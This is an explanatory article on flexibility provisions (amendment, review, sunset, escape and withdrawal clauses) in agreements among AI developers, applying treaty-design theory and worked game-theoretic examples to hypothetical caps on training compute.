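# Flexibility and amendment provisions in agreements among AI developers

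## What are flexibility provisions, and which agreements among AI developers need them?

Flexibility provisions are clauses that let an agreement's terms, or one party's duties under it, change after signature. In treaties, they usually appear at the end and set out how the parties may amend the text, suspend a duty or leave. Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) development need them because the parties must write rules for systems that nobody has built yet. Interest in such agreements is growing. In July 2026, the broadcaster CNA reported, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology firms asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, two of the companies that a pacing agreement would slow.

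Suppose several developers agree never to use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a single model. They choose this limit because, in their experience, larger training runs produce more capable and therefore more dangerous models. A year later, one of them finds a better training method and uses a tenth of the permitted operations to train a model that outperforms everything built at the limit. Nobody has broken the agreement, but it no longer limits the danger as the parties intended.

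Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2025, though no such agreement was in force. GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet beat it at many useful tasks, including coding and search, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI. The reduction came from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a vast body of text. Until about September 2024, most language models took a hundred times as much computation in the earlier stage, pre-training, as in post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round figures, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million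 on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

Those figures cover only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected later models to return to larger runs soon, so a limit rewritten in 2025 to fit GPT-5 might soon have needed rewriting again.

### What a limit on computation measures

"Compute" means the computation that goes into an AI model, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that an ordinary laptop would need 30 million years to perform 10^27 of them. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training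 run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the full text in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It is less clear whether a large model's training should count towards a small model's total when a developer uses the large model to write practice material for the small one. Epoch AI raises this question without settling it, and California's definition does not mention the case.

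In ordinary usage, a frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models among the most capable in existence. SB 53 applies the term to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. Because the statutory definition depends on training compute rather than capability, a tenfold saving in compute could let a company train one of the most capable models without meeting that definition.

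Regulating compute is cruder than regulating dangerous abilities directly, but a developer can estimate compute before a training run begins. An AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules its makers wrote, and engineers cannot read its abilities off its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine its output. They have to test for abilities, which they can do only once there is something to test. SB 53 requires officials who review its definitions to consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Parties to an AI agreement are likely to choose a compute threshold for the same reasons, and so to end up with a number that becomes a worse measure of danger over time. Flexibility provisions let them correct the threshold when that happens.

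### The main clauses

Six kinds of clause recur in this subject. The examples below either continue the story of the developers and their limit or come from existing law.

- An amendment is a formal change to the text, and it usually binds only the parties that accept it. The developers might replace their limit on operations with a limit on scores in tests of dangerous skills. A company that refused the new version would still owe only the old duty.
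- An adjustment changes a number, a list or an annex by a quicker procedure than amendment. A vote among the developers could lower the limit from 10^27 to 10^26 and leave the rest of the text alone.
- A review clause creates a duty to re-examine an agreement at a set time or after a set event. SB 53 has one: by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to make them.
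- A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. International commodity agreements typically begin with a term of five to seven years and then expire, according to Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001).
- An escape clause lets a party suspend a duty for a time, under stated conditions, while staying in the agreement. World trade rules contain escape clauses for shocks such as a sudden surge in steel imports.
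- A withdrawal clause lets a party leave altogether, usually after a notice period. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cites a random sample of 142 treaties, most of them between two countries, in which 60 percent had such a clause. The usual notice was twelve or six months, and the large majority of withdrawal clauses demand no reasons.

Negotiators rarely need all of these clauses at once, because they partly replace one another. An escape clause is less necessary in an agreement that lasts a single year or that any party can leave at will. Parties also gain flexibility without using any clause. Helfer's list of informal methods includes interpreting an ambiguous term in one's own favour, staying away from meetings and non-compliance. For instance, a developer subject to the limit could decide that "training" means only pre-training. Informal methods become more attractive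 when the formal procedures for changing an agreement are slow or unavailable.

### Exceptions and new rules

The political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal distinguish adaptive from transformative flexibility. Adaptive flexibility handles an exceptional case without changing the rules. Their main example is an escape clause, which isolates a special problem, such as the steel surge, so that it doesn't disrupt the wider trading system. Transformative flexibility changes the rules themselves, typically through a clause that permits renegotiation or a sunset date that forces it.

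The distinction determines which clause will help the developers. Suppose a government asks one of them to exceed the limit once, to build a model that can repair software after a large cyberattack. An escape clause suits that request because the request concerns one party and one purpose, and the limit stays in place. The cheaper training method, by contrast, will not go away, other parties can learn or rediscover it, and it makes the limit itself wrong. Letting one company suspend its duty for six months would not correct the limit. The developers would have to adjust the number or negotiate a different rule, and an agreement with only an escape clause would give them no procedure for either.

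Withdrawal doesn't fit neatly under either label. When one of many parties leaves a treaty, the rules still bind the rest, but a treaty between two states ends when either leaves. A limit agreed by only two governments would therefore last only as long as both wanted to keep it.

An agreement can also be transformed without a special clause. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade agreement from the 1940s, had no sunset date. Its members met in periodic rounds of negotiation, and Koremenos and colleagues credit those rounds with easing the transition to its successor, the World Trade Organization. Regular meetings can partly replace a renegotiation clause, provided the members keep attending and want the change.

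### Too rigid or too loose

Helfer, a legal scholar, compares these clauses to insurance policies: a state that can revise or renounce its commitments risks less by joining, so more states will join and they may accept deeper obligations. But a party may also abuse the clauses by invoking them whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and others who foresee this have less reason to spend money on complying themselves. If the clauses are too hard to use, negotiators may fail to agree at all, or the parties may sign and then violate the terms when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

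Few AI developers would probably sign up to a limit that no one could change for ten years, and those that did would feel growing pressure to cheat once they saw it constrain harmless work or miss dangerous work. If any company could suspend the limit on its own judgement, developers would sign readily, but the limit would not restrain any of them when it mattered. Lawmakers face a similar problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early on AI can entrench ineffective policies, but waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks.

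How an agreement strikes this balance depends a good deal on what sort of agreement it is.

### Three kinds of arrangement

Most of the theory of flexibility comes from the study of treaties, but it does not apply only to states. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal define international institutions as "explicit arrangements, negotiated among international actors". They observe that these actors are usually states but do not make this part of the definition, and they note that multinational firms also help to shape institutions. A written agreement that AI companies negotiate across borders therefore fits the definition, but an unspoken understanding in which each company slows down because it sees the others do so does not.

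Joint texts signed by companies are the agreements most similar to the developers' limit. The best known is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, signed by six technology executives. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. All six lead American companies, so the accord is only loosely "international". The signatories of a joint text can change it by agreement, and a company can stop complying without breaching a treaty or a contract. The accord's signatories left open the possibility of turning its measures into laws or regulations. For now, it is a step towards self-regulation, according to Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank.

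A single company's published safety policy is easier still to change, because the company can rewrite it alone. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage severe risks from its models, in September 2023, and by July 2026 had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" and expects to make further changes and log them publicly. Such a policy doesn't strictly fit the political scientists' definition, since the company doesn't negotiate it with anyone. It is still relevant here because companies take one another into account when writing their policies. Anthropic's, for example, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

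Until recently these policies had little legal force. SB 53 changed that for large frontier developers. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If it fails to follow its own framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenues in the billions could afford that, so the duty to explain each change in public may restrain it more than the fine. The penalty applies to the framework that the law requires, and a company may have made other safety promises elsewhere. Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks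 in New York and Illinois.

Agreements between states are at the other end of the scale. A treaty binds the governments that ratify it, and they must then bind the developers on their territory through national law. Developers may lobby, but only the states can amend the text, and a company cannot withdraw while its government stays in. Published drafts of AI treaties follow this pattern. Change is likely to be slow, since governments must agree on a new text and may then have to change their own laws to match.

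Leaving out a withdrawal clause also matters more in a treaty than in a voluntary accord, because a treaty is legally binding. A company can leave a voluntary accord even if it has no such clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as Helfer explains, a state may leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

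## Why would uncertain parties want an agreement they can change?

Parties that can change an agreement can cooperate without committing to terms that may later harm them. Koremenos and colleagues turned this idea into the Rational Design framework, a set of testable predictions about when states will build flexibility into their agreements.

The argument assumes that actors design institutions deliberately and out of self-interest, and that they value future gains enough to make cooperation worth sustaining. It also assumes that negotiating and running an agreement takes resources, which economists call transaction costs, and that the actors are risk-averse, so they would choose a sure gain of 5 over a coin toss between 0 and 10.

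The assumption that future benefits will sustain cooperation is weakest for AI developers. Koremenos and colleagues set aside crises, in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones. A developer that expected its next model to give it a permanent lead would be in a similar position, and the prospect of another ten years of cooperation might do little to restrain it.

### What the parties may not know

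The framework separates three kinds of uncertainty, illustrated here with a cap on training computation. Uncertainty about behaviour means not knowing what the others are doing, such as whether a rival is secretly training a model above the cap. Uncertainty about the state of the world means not knowing an action's consequences, such as whether models trained just below the cap are dangerous. Uncertainty about preferences means not knowing what the others want, such as whether a rival supports the cap because it is worried about safety or because it wants time to catch up.

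Real disputes often mix these kinds of uncertainty. When European governments restricted imports of American beef from hormone-treated cattle, nobody was sure at first whether the hormones were harmful, or whether Europe was protecting its consumers or its farmers. Labelling the beef would have let shoppers decide for themselves, but governments doubted that they could police the labels. A World Trade Organization panel eventually ruled that the hormones posed no health threat, which answered the scientific question but left open whom Europe was protecting and whether labels could be policed.

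Flexibility provisions help parties deal with uncertainty about the state of the world, but do not reduce uncertainty about each other's behaviour. A developer that suspects its rivals of cheating gains little from a right to revise a cap, because it would suspect them of cheating on the new one too.

### When to expect more flexibility, and when less

Koremenos and colleagues call their predictions conjectures because they did not derive them all from a single formal model. Each conjecture describes what should happen when one factor changes and everything else stays the same.

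Conjecture F1 is that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. The reasoning is the same as in Helfer's comparison with insurance. However, if uncertainty is high and the expected benefits are low, risk-averse states will avoid rigid commitments and may pass up cooperation. Flexibility is most useful when the gains are worth pursuing and the uncertainty is manageable.

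F1 does not specify what kind of flexibility the parties need. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010), a study of climate negotiations, argues that this depends on who faces the uncertainty. Parties need transformative flexibility when the uncertainty affects all of them, such as uncertainty about how much computation a dangerous model will take in three years, and adaptive flexibility, such as an escape clause, when it falls mainly on some of them.

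Thompson also describes two rival explanations for flexible agreements. Powerful states may get the clauses they prefer, and states that would find compliance expensive may push for flexibility because it lowers the cost. A developer that asks for an adjustable cap may be unsure about the danger, or it may expect the cap to hold it back, and the clause would look the same in either case.

Conjecture F2 is that flexibility increases with the severity of the distribution problem, which arises when several agreements would benefit everyone but the parties disagree about which to choose. This can happen without uncertainty, as when Canada and the United States know the size of a salmon harvest but disagree over their shares. Developers might likewise agree that some cap is worthwhile, while those with the most chips want a high one and those with the most efficient methods want a low one. The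 longer the deal will last, the harder each side will bargain, since it will have to live with the result. A shorter term, or a promise to renegotiate, lowers the stakes. Koremenos and colleagues cite a formal result that, under certain conditions, a series of short agreements preserves the long-run incentive to cooperate.

Conjecture F3 is that agreements with more parties are less flexible. Renegotiation among many parties is slow and expensive. Members of larger groups also have more incentive to interpret an escape clause too generously, so some models include a penalty for using one. They also have more incentive to engage in hold-up, which means using a renegotiation to extract better terms from parties that have already made costly commitments. For instance, if one developer has cancelled a data centre to comply with the cap, a rival could threaten to block renewal unless it gets a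 higher cap.

Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that agreements with more parties are less flexible (F3). As an example, they say governments renegotiate commodity agreements among about forty countries much less often than monetary agreements among the G7. Larger groups can still have other kinds of flexibility. They might combine escape clauses with central monitoring, or give a standing body the power to adjust the terms. The number of parties may have little effect on withdrawal clauses, since a party can leave without getting everyone else to agree on new terms.

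Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) acknowledge in *Rational Design*, their conclusion to the same project, that all three conjectures omit the benefits of rigidity. If each side's gains depend on the other doing exactly what it promised, both may prefer terms that neither can loosen. Two governments would be in that position if they traded the closure of one large data centre for inspections of another.

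### Pooling knowledge and keeping a veto

Parties can also try to reduce uncertainty instead of making their rules easier to change. Conjecture C2 is that centralization, meaning how far a single body carries out important tasks for everyone, increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. States coordinate their scientific work in Antarctica, and international economic organizations do research that their members jointly pay for. AI developers could similarly pay for a joint testing centre. But a party may benefit from everyone else's information while having reasons to hide its own. For example, a company whose model did badly on a safety test might not want its rivals and regulators to see the result. Koremenos and colleagues note that an institution can help by structuring how its members communicate.

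The other response to uncertainty is to keep control. Conjecture V3 is that individual control over an institution's decisions increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. A veto protects a risk-averse party against decisions it cannot foresee, and requiring a large majority gives groups similar protection. Koremenos and colleagues regard an escape clause as a sort of private veto, because it lets a party exempt itself from a rule without blocking the rule for others.

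Vetoes fit awkwardly with F1, since a veto that protects a party from a bad change also lets it block a good one. If a new training method makes the cap too loose, the developer that invented the method benefits from leaving the cap where it is, and a veto for every party would let that developer block a tighter one.

The Antarctic Treaty eased this tension by loosening its amendment rules after thirty years. Until then, the parties met every two years and could change the agreement only by unanimous consent. Afterward, any of them could press for renegotiation under majority rule. By that point they knew much more about how the treaty worked, and so about what they might lose in a vote. The same sequence could work for a cap on AI training, but the first stage would have to be far shorter than thirty years.

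### Koremenos's renegotiation model

The framework's conjectures give the direction of an effect but not its size. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) worked out more exactly when parties should plan to renegotiate. She compares an agreement to a product that buyers can judge only by using it.

Two states can sign one agreement that lasts two periods, or a one-period agreement followed by renegotiation and a second one-period agreement. They know the total gain, g, but not how it will divide in practice. They expect the first state to get m and the second to get g − m. In fact, the first state's outcome in a given period is

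m + e + u₁

and the second's is

g − (m + e) + u₂.

Here e is the error in the expected division. Chance sets it when the agreement begins, and it stays the same afterwards. The u terms are noise, meaning changes in each state's fortunes that are unrelated to the agreement and differ from one period to the next. Each state sees only its total outcome, so it has to work out how much of any surprise comes from e.

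In Koremenos's example, two states invest equally in a research venture that will yield $25 billion, and each expects half. The first state had expected a national income of $1 trillion and gets $1.05 trillion. The venture may have contributed to the extra $50 billion, but so may good weather for farmers. With more years of data, the states can separate the venture's effect from the weather's. If the first state's industry turns out to benefit more, they can renegotiate so that the first state invests more, which brings the shares back to roughly what both expected.

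Two predictions follow. Renegotiation is worth more when the division of gains is more uncertain, because risk-averse states value the chance to undo a lopsided result. Noise reduces its value, because the parties learn less from the first period about what to correct. The benefit of renegotiating must also outweigh the burden. Without that burden, states would renegotiate whenever they learned something new.

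Koremenos ran simulations to illustrate both predictions. The total gain was 8, each state expected 4, and the actual division could favour either state by 2. When the chance of a lopsided result was 30 percent in each direction, the states did better with one long agreement. As she raised that chance towards 50 percent, they did better with the renegotiated agreement. In separate runs, she kept uncertainty about the division constant and added noise, and the states' preference switched from renegotiation to the long agreement.

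More uncertainty also makes the states more likely to sign nothing. States can always get out of bad terms by breaking the agreement. If breaking it had no consequences, they would do it often and have less use for fixed terms. *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (Koremenos, 2016) argues that uncertainty is a major cause of broken agreements, so agreements that accommodate it should be less likely to fail.

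Koremenos makes the simplifying assumption that the parties' relative bargaining power stays constant, so renegotiation restores the division of gains they originally expected. If the party that gained more also became more powerful, it would keep part of its windfall, and renegotiation would be worth less to risk-averse parties. She defends the assumption partly by arguing that the gains from some agreements are small compared with a state's whole economy. But a cap on training could affect most of an AI developer's business, so the assumption matters a good deal for AI.

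### How accurate must a review be?

Koremenos focuses on how the parties divide a known gain, but she notes that the total gain may also be uncertain. Parties that learn they are probably losing from an agreement can decline to sign another. A simple example shows how valuable that option can be.

Suppose two developers are considering a two-period cap on training. The cap is equally likely to be well placed, in which case each developer gains 10 per period, or misplaced, in which case each loses 14 per period. Without an agreement, each gets 0. For simplicity, assume they care only about the expected total and value both periods equally.

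If the deal is rigid, each developer gains 20 over two periods when the cap is well placed and loses 28 when it is misplaced. The expected value is

½ × 20 + ½ × (−28) = −4,

so nobody signs.

The agreement could also include a review after the first period. The review would lower each developer's payoff by 1, show for certain whether the cap is well placed, and let the developers leave if it isn't.

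- The first period is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−14) = −2.
- The review costs 1.
- The second period is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because the developers stay only if the cap is well placed.

The developers expect to lose 2 in the first period and 1 on the review, then gain 5 in the second period. The total is −2 − 1 + 5 = 2, so both sign. The cap is as likely to be misplaced as before, but the developers now bear the loss for one period instead of two.

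Reviews can be wrong, and tests of AI systems can miss dangers or raise false alarms. Suppose that the review is right with probability q, regardless of the kind of cap, and that the developers follow its conclusion. The second period then has four possible outcomes.

| The cap is | The review is | Probability | The developers | Second-period payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | Right | q/2 | Stay | 10 |
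| Well placed | Wrong | (1 − q)/2 | Leave | 0 |
| Misplaced | Right | q/2 | Leave | 0 |
| Misplaced | Wrong | (1 − q)/2 | Stay | −14 |

The second period is therefore worth 5q − 7(1 − q), or 12q − 7. Subtracting the first-period loss of 2 and the review cost of 1 gives a total of

12q − 10.

This is positive only if q is greater than 10/12, or five sixths. A review that is right 80 percent of the time sounds useful, but it would make the deal worth −0.4, and the developers would not sign. (If q falls below 7/12, they would do better to ignore the review and leave whatever it finds, but the deal is already a bad one by then.)

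The threshold depends on how long the agreement can last. If the developers could stay for three periods after the review instead of one, the total would be 36q − 24, and they would sign if q exceeded two thirds. A longer agreement also gives them a reason to delay the review if waiting would make it more accurate. A ten-period agreement with a single review is worth 9.6 if the review comes after the first period and is right 70 percent of the time. Waiting until after the second period for a review that is right 90 percent of the time raises the value to 25.4, even though the developers risk another period under a misplaced cap. Koremenos reaches the same conclusion in the longer version of her model, where more noise leads to a later renegotiation.

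Exit rights also have a drawback that the example leaves out. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the possibility of exit lowers the optimal initial level of cooperation.

### When learning ends a good agreement

Both developers in the example gain or lose together, so they always agree about whether to stay. But information can do harm when it reveals that one party is gaining at the other's expense. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that favours one of two parties, but neither knows which. Rewards arrive at random and go only to the favoured party, so the first reward reveals which party that is. Either party can quit at any time, which ends the agreement for both.

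Suppose an agreement between two parties gives the favoured one 10 per period on average and the other nothing, and each would get 3 outside it. While either party is equally likely to be favoured, both expect 5 and stay. Once they learn who is favoured, the other party leaves. Their combined payoff then drops from 10 to 6, and the favoured party's payoff falls from 10 to 3.

In Koremenos's model, the parties could save this agreement by having the winner hand over 4 and keep 6, which would leave both better off than they would be outside it. In Bowen and colleagues' model, the parties can only stay or quit. A review clause for AI developers is therefore safer if the parties can also adjust the terms than if they can respond to bad news only by leaving.

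Bowen and colleagues also consider benefits to people outside the agreement, which last only as long as the agreement does. When the two parties are alike and these outside benefits matter enough, information should ideally arrive as slowly as possible while still leaving both parties a reason to take part. This result is uncomfortable for AI agreements because much of the benefit of a cap on dangerous training would go to the public. Frequent reviews might suit the developers but end the agreement sooner than the public would like.

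### Why not write every contingency into the agreement?

In principle, the developers could do without reviews by writing what economists call a complete contract, which sets out what each party owes in every possible situation. Koremenos assumes that this is too burdensome for states ever to do, and Thompson considers it impossible for most continuing international issues. Even ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone will find a cheaper training method or whether a rival will refuse to sign, produce 1,024 combinations. The parties would have to bargain over all of them, although only one will occur.

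Many contingencies are also hard to check. The developers could agree that the cap lapses if it proves misplaced, but someone would still have to decide whether it had, so even a complete contract would need to include a review.

Leaving a gap in an agreement only postpones the problem, because somebody will eventually have to fill it. World trade rules let countries impose protective tariffs in special cases, but the rules were vague about which cases qualified. Bowen and colleagues recount that the World Trade Organization's appeals body made those decisions, and that the United States, after repeatedly losing, disabled the body in 2019.

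The choice between a rule and a procedure depends on what the parties can foresee. A rule works well for an event they can name in advance, verify and agree on how to handle. For example, the developers could agree that the cap falls tenfold if anyone matches the best existing model on a named set of tests with a tenth of the computation. A procedure is better when they expect to need changes but cannot tell which ones, provided that using it is less burdensome than keeping outdated terms. Koremenos matches different procedures to different kinds of uncertainty.

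| What the parties face | Procedure that suits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the division of gains that experience can settle | A fixed first term, one renegotiation, then an indefinite agreement | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Repeated economic shocks, with few parties | A series of short agreements | Agreements among the finance ministers of five large economies |
| Repeated economic shocks, with many parties | A body with the power to adjust the terms | International Monetary Fund |
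| Political shocks such as wars and banking panics | Temporary suspension | The gold standard |

A cap on AI training is more like the cases of repeated shocks than like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One renegotiation would not be enough, because new training methods keep changing what a given amount of computation can produce. Half a dozen companies could manage with a series of short-term agreements, but a treaty among a hundred states would probably need a body with the power to change the cap.

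All of this theory assumes, roughly, that parties know the possible outcomes and their odds. The political scientist Alexander Wendt objected that some outcomes are truly unknown. Koremenos and colleagues accepted the criticism but replied that states rarely build extensive institutions under those conditions. Negotiators first develop a shared understanding of the problem, as they did in the early years of the climate talks. AI developers may have less time for that. If they cannot list what might go wrong with a cap, they cannot calculate whether a review would be accurate enough to justify signing. They can still agree on a procedure without such a list, but each would be accepting future decisions it cannot imagine, which is a strong reason to demand a veto.

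## How does weak enforcement change how much flexibility is safe?

No court can force a powerful state to honour an AI treaty, and a voluntary accord among companies gives a court nothing to enforce. The parties themselves have to deter cheating, usually by threatening to stop complying if someone else does. A clause that excuses a party from its duties might weaken that threat by letting cheats claim that it covers them. But it might also save an agreement when one party temporarily cannot bear the terms and would otherwise break them.

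The Rational Design framework doesn't predict which effect is stronger. Koremenos and colleagues define the enforcement problem as the strength of each party's incentive to cheat on an agreement, even one that makes everyone better off. They expect a severe enforcement problem to lead to smaller memberships (conjecture M1), wider scope (S3) and more centralization (C4). Cheating is easier to deter in a small group, and a central body can expose it. Wider scope lets parties deter cheating on one issue with the prospect of retaliation on another. For example, American leaders might resist calls for a tariff on European wine because they expect Europe to retaliate against American beef. But the conjectures on flexibility (F1 to F3) cover uncertainty, distribution and numbers, not enforcement.

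Other work on enforcement fills the gap, but its implications conflict. Some of it explains how flexibility keeps weakly enforced agreements from collapsing, and some explains how parties exploit flexibility.

### Why an escape clause has to cost something

Governments that sign a trade agreement cannot foresee how hard their own industries will press for protection. A sudden fall in prices may create so much pressure that a government gains more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, even if it would cooperate in ordinary years. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models this problem with two countries. The countries first agree on k, the cost of using an escape clause. In every later period, each country learns how much pressure it faces at home and then chooses to comply, to use the clause and bear the cost, or to break the agreement,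 which avoids the cost but permanently ends cooperation.

If k, the penalty for using the escape clause, is very low, both countries use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If k is very high, neither country uses the clause, and the first severe shock destroys the agreement. At moderate values, a country complies under light pressure, accepts the penalty and uses the clause under heavy pressure, and then returns to full compliance. The upper limit on k, which Rosendorff and Milner call K, is the penalty at which a country would be indifferent between accepting it and leaving the agreement forever.

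Nobody has to collect the payment by force. A country pays openly because this shows the others that it means to return, and they tolerate the lapse because they may need the clause themselves one day. An international body only has to check that the country has paid and tell the others. In the model, k is simply lost. In practice it can be compensation to trading partners, a plan to restructure the protected industry, or the legal work of proving that imports caused an injury. (Trade safeguards differ in cost, and governments have used the cheaper ones much more often.)

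### The price of escape: a worked example

Suppose two developers have agreed to a cap on training computation. In each period, each gets 3 if both comply and 1 if neither does. If only one complies, it gets 0 and the other normally gets 5. Each developer also has a one-in-ten chance in any period of a shock, such as an offer of a huge contract that requires a larger model, and it then gets 12 for exceeding the cap. The two never have a shock in the same period. Their discount factor is 0.8, so a payoff in the next period is worth 80 percent of the same payoff now, and a payoff of 1 in every period forever is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5.

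First, assume there is no escape clause and that any cheating ends cooperation permanently. Cheating in a normal period gives a developer 5 immediately and 1 per period afterwards, which is worth 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9. During a shock, cheating is worth 12 + 0.8 × 5 = 16. Even perfect cooperation forever would be worth only 3 × 5 = 15, so a developer with a shock cheats. One or the other has a shock in a fifth of all periods, so the deal ends after five periods on average. Its value to each developer at the start, V, satisfies

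V = 0.8(3 + 0.8V) + 0.1(12 + 4) + 0.1(0 + 4),

which gives V = 12.2. Complying in a normal period is then worth 3 + 0.8 × 12.2, or about 12.8, which is more than the 9 from cheating. Only shocks threaten the deal.

Koremenos and colleagues measure an enforcement problem by the lowest discount factor that would sustain cooperation. In this example, that threshold is 0.5 if the payoff from cheating never exceeds 5, and 9/11, or about 0.82, if the payoff can reach 12. The developers' discount factor is 0.8, which is high enough in the first case but slightly too low in the second.

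Adding an escape clause lets a developer exceed the cap for one period if it pays k to the other developer, after which cooperation resumes. Complying and paying lead to the same future, so a developer choosing between them only needs to compare its payoffs in the current period.

- In a normal period, using the clause gives 5 − k and complying gives 3. The developer complies if k is greater than 2.
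- In a shock, using the clause gives 12 − k and complying still gives 3. The developer uses the clause if k is less than 9.

A payment between 2 and 9 therefore means that the developers use the clause in shocks and at no other time. They must also prefer paying to breaking the deal. The deal's value with the clause, W, satisfies

W = 0.8 × 3 + 0.1(12 − k) + 0.1k + 0.8W.

The payments cancel on average because each developer is as likely to receive k as to pay it, and W is 18. Paying during a shock is worth 12 − k + 0.8 × 18, or 26.4 − k, while breaking the deal is worth 16. The developer therefore prefers to pay when k is below 10.4, which includes every payment between 2 and 9.

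The deal is worth more with an escape clause than the 15 that perfect compliance would bring, because exceeding the cap in a shock gives the two developers a combined payoff of 12, while complying gives them only 6. Rosendorff and Milner compare their argument to the legal theory of efficient breach, which holds that breaking a contract is sometimes better for the parties than performing it. But these payoffs cover only the developers, so a clause that is efficient for them could be harmful overall if exceeding the cap endangers other people.

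How much flexibility is safe also depends on how much a developer loses when it is cheated. If it lost 26 instead of nothing, the deal with the clause would bring each developer an average of 1 per period, no more than it would get without a deal. This may partly explain why arms control treaties rarely contain escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty have none. Their own explanation is that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. A company racing to release a model faces sudden pressures, as leaders do over trade, but one lapse could do as much damage as in arms control.

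### How weak enforcement narrows the range

The example assumes that the developers care a lot about the future and always catch a breach. If they care less about the future or miss some breaches, a developer has less to lose by breaking the deal, so it will agree to pay only a smaller amount. The floor stays at 2 because it depends on the everyday temptation to cheat.

With a discount factor of 0.6, a developer in a shock would rather break the deal than pay more than 3.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would pay at most 2.6. Below about 0.43, no payment is both high enough to prevent casual use and low enough for anyone to pay. Rosendorff and Milner write that an escape clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, but they count a period in which a country pays to escape as cooperation. At very low discount factors, the payment would have to be so low that the developers escaped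 all the time.

Poor detection has the same effect. If the discount factor is again 0.8, but a developer can exceed the cap secretly and the other catches it only half the time, skipping the payment carries half the risk, and the ceiling on the payment drops from 10.4 to 5.2. An agreement with weak monitoring therefore needs an escape clause with a lower payment than one with strong monitoring. If the chance of detection is below about 19 percent, no payment works, and the agreement cannot have a useful escape clause.

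### Milder punishment

The parties could also omit the escape clause and punish cheating less severely. Downs and Rocke, in *Optimal Imperfection?*, interpret the weak enforcement provisions of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as a way to cope with interest groups that demand trade protection at unpredictable times. If retaliation is temporary, a shock interrupts cooperation without ending it.

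In the example, one period of retaliation is slightly too short to stop the developers from cheating in normal periods, but two periods are enough. A developer still cheats in a shock, after which both developers ignore the cap for two periods and then resume cooperating.

| Arrangement | Expected total for each developer |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 5.0 |
| Permanent retaliation | 12.2 |
| Two periods of retaliation | 15.1 |
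| Escape clause with a cost just above 2 that nobody receives | 17.0 |
| Escape clause with a payment of 2 to 9 to the other developer | 18.0 |

Mild punishment works better than permanent retaliation here, but an escape clause works better than either because cooperation resumes immediately. Milder punishment also deters less. According to Rosendorff and Milner's account of the argument, shorter punishments support less cooperation, so the developers might have to settle for a looser cap that they would be less tempted to break.

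In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs describes a "managerial school" of scholars who doubt that punishment matters much. They hold that states seldom break treaties deliberately, and that most violations result from ambiguous texts or a state's inability to comply, which sanctions do little to fix. This would describe a developer that misjudged whether fine-tuning counted towards its compute total, but not one that hid a training run. Other developers could respond to the misjudgment by clarifying the rule.

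The managerial school relies on evidence that compliance is generally good despite little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, question what this evidence means, because parties can easily comply with an agreement that requires little of them. Every developer would comply with a cap set above anything it planned to train, but that compliance would not show how it would respond to a cap that forced it to scale back its plans.

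### Harder bargaining and deeper commitments

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models bargaining and enforcement together and finds that caring more about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can also delay it, because each side bargains harder over terms that will last. Negotiators who try to make an agreement last as long as possible may therefore take longer to reach one. Fearon argues that this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than theories that look only at enforcement.

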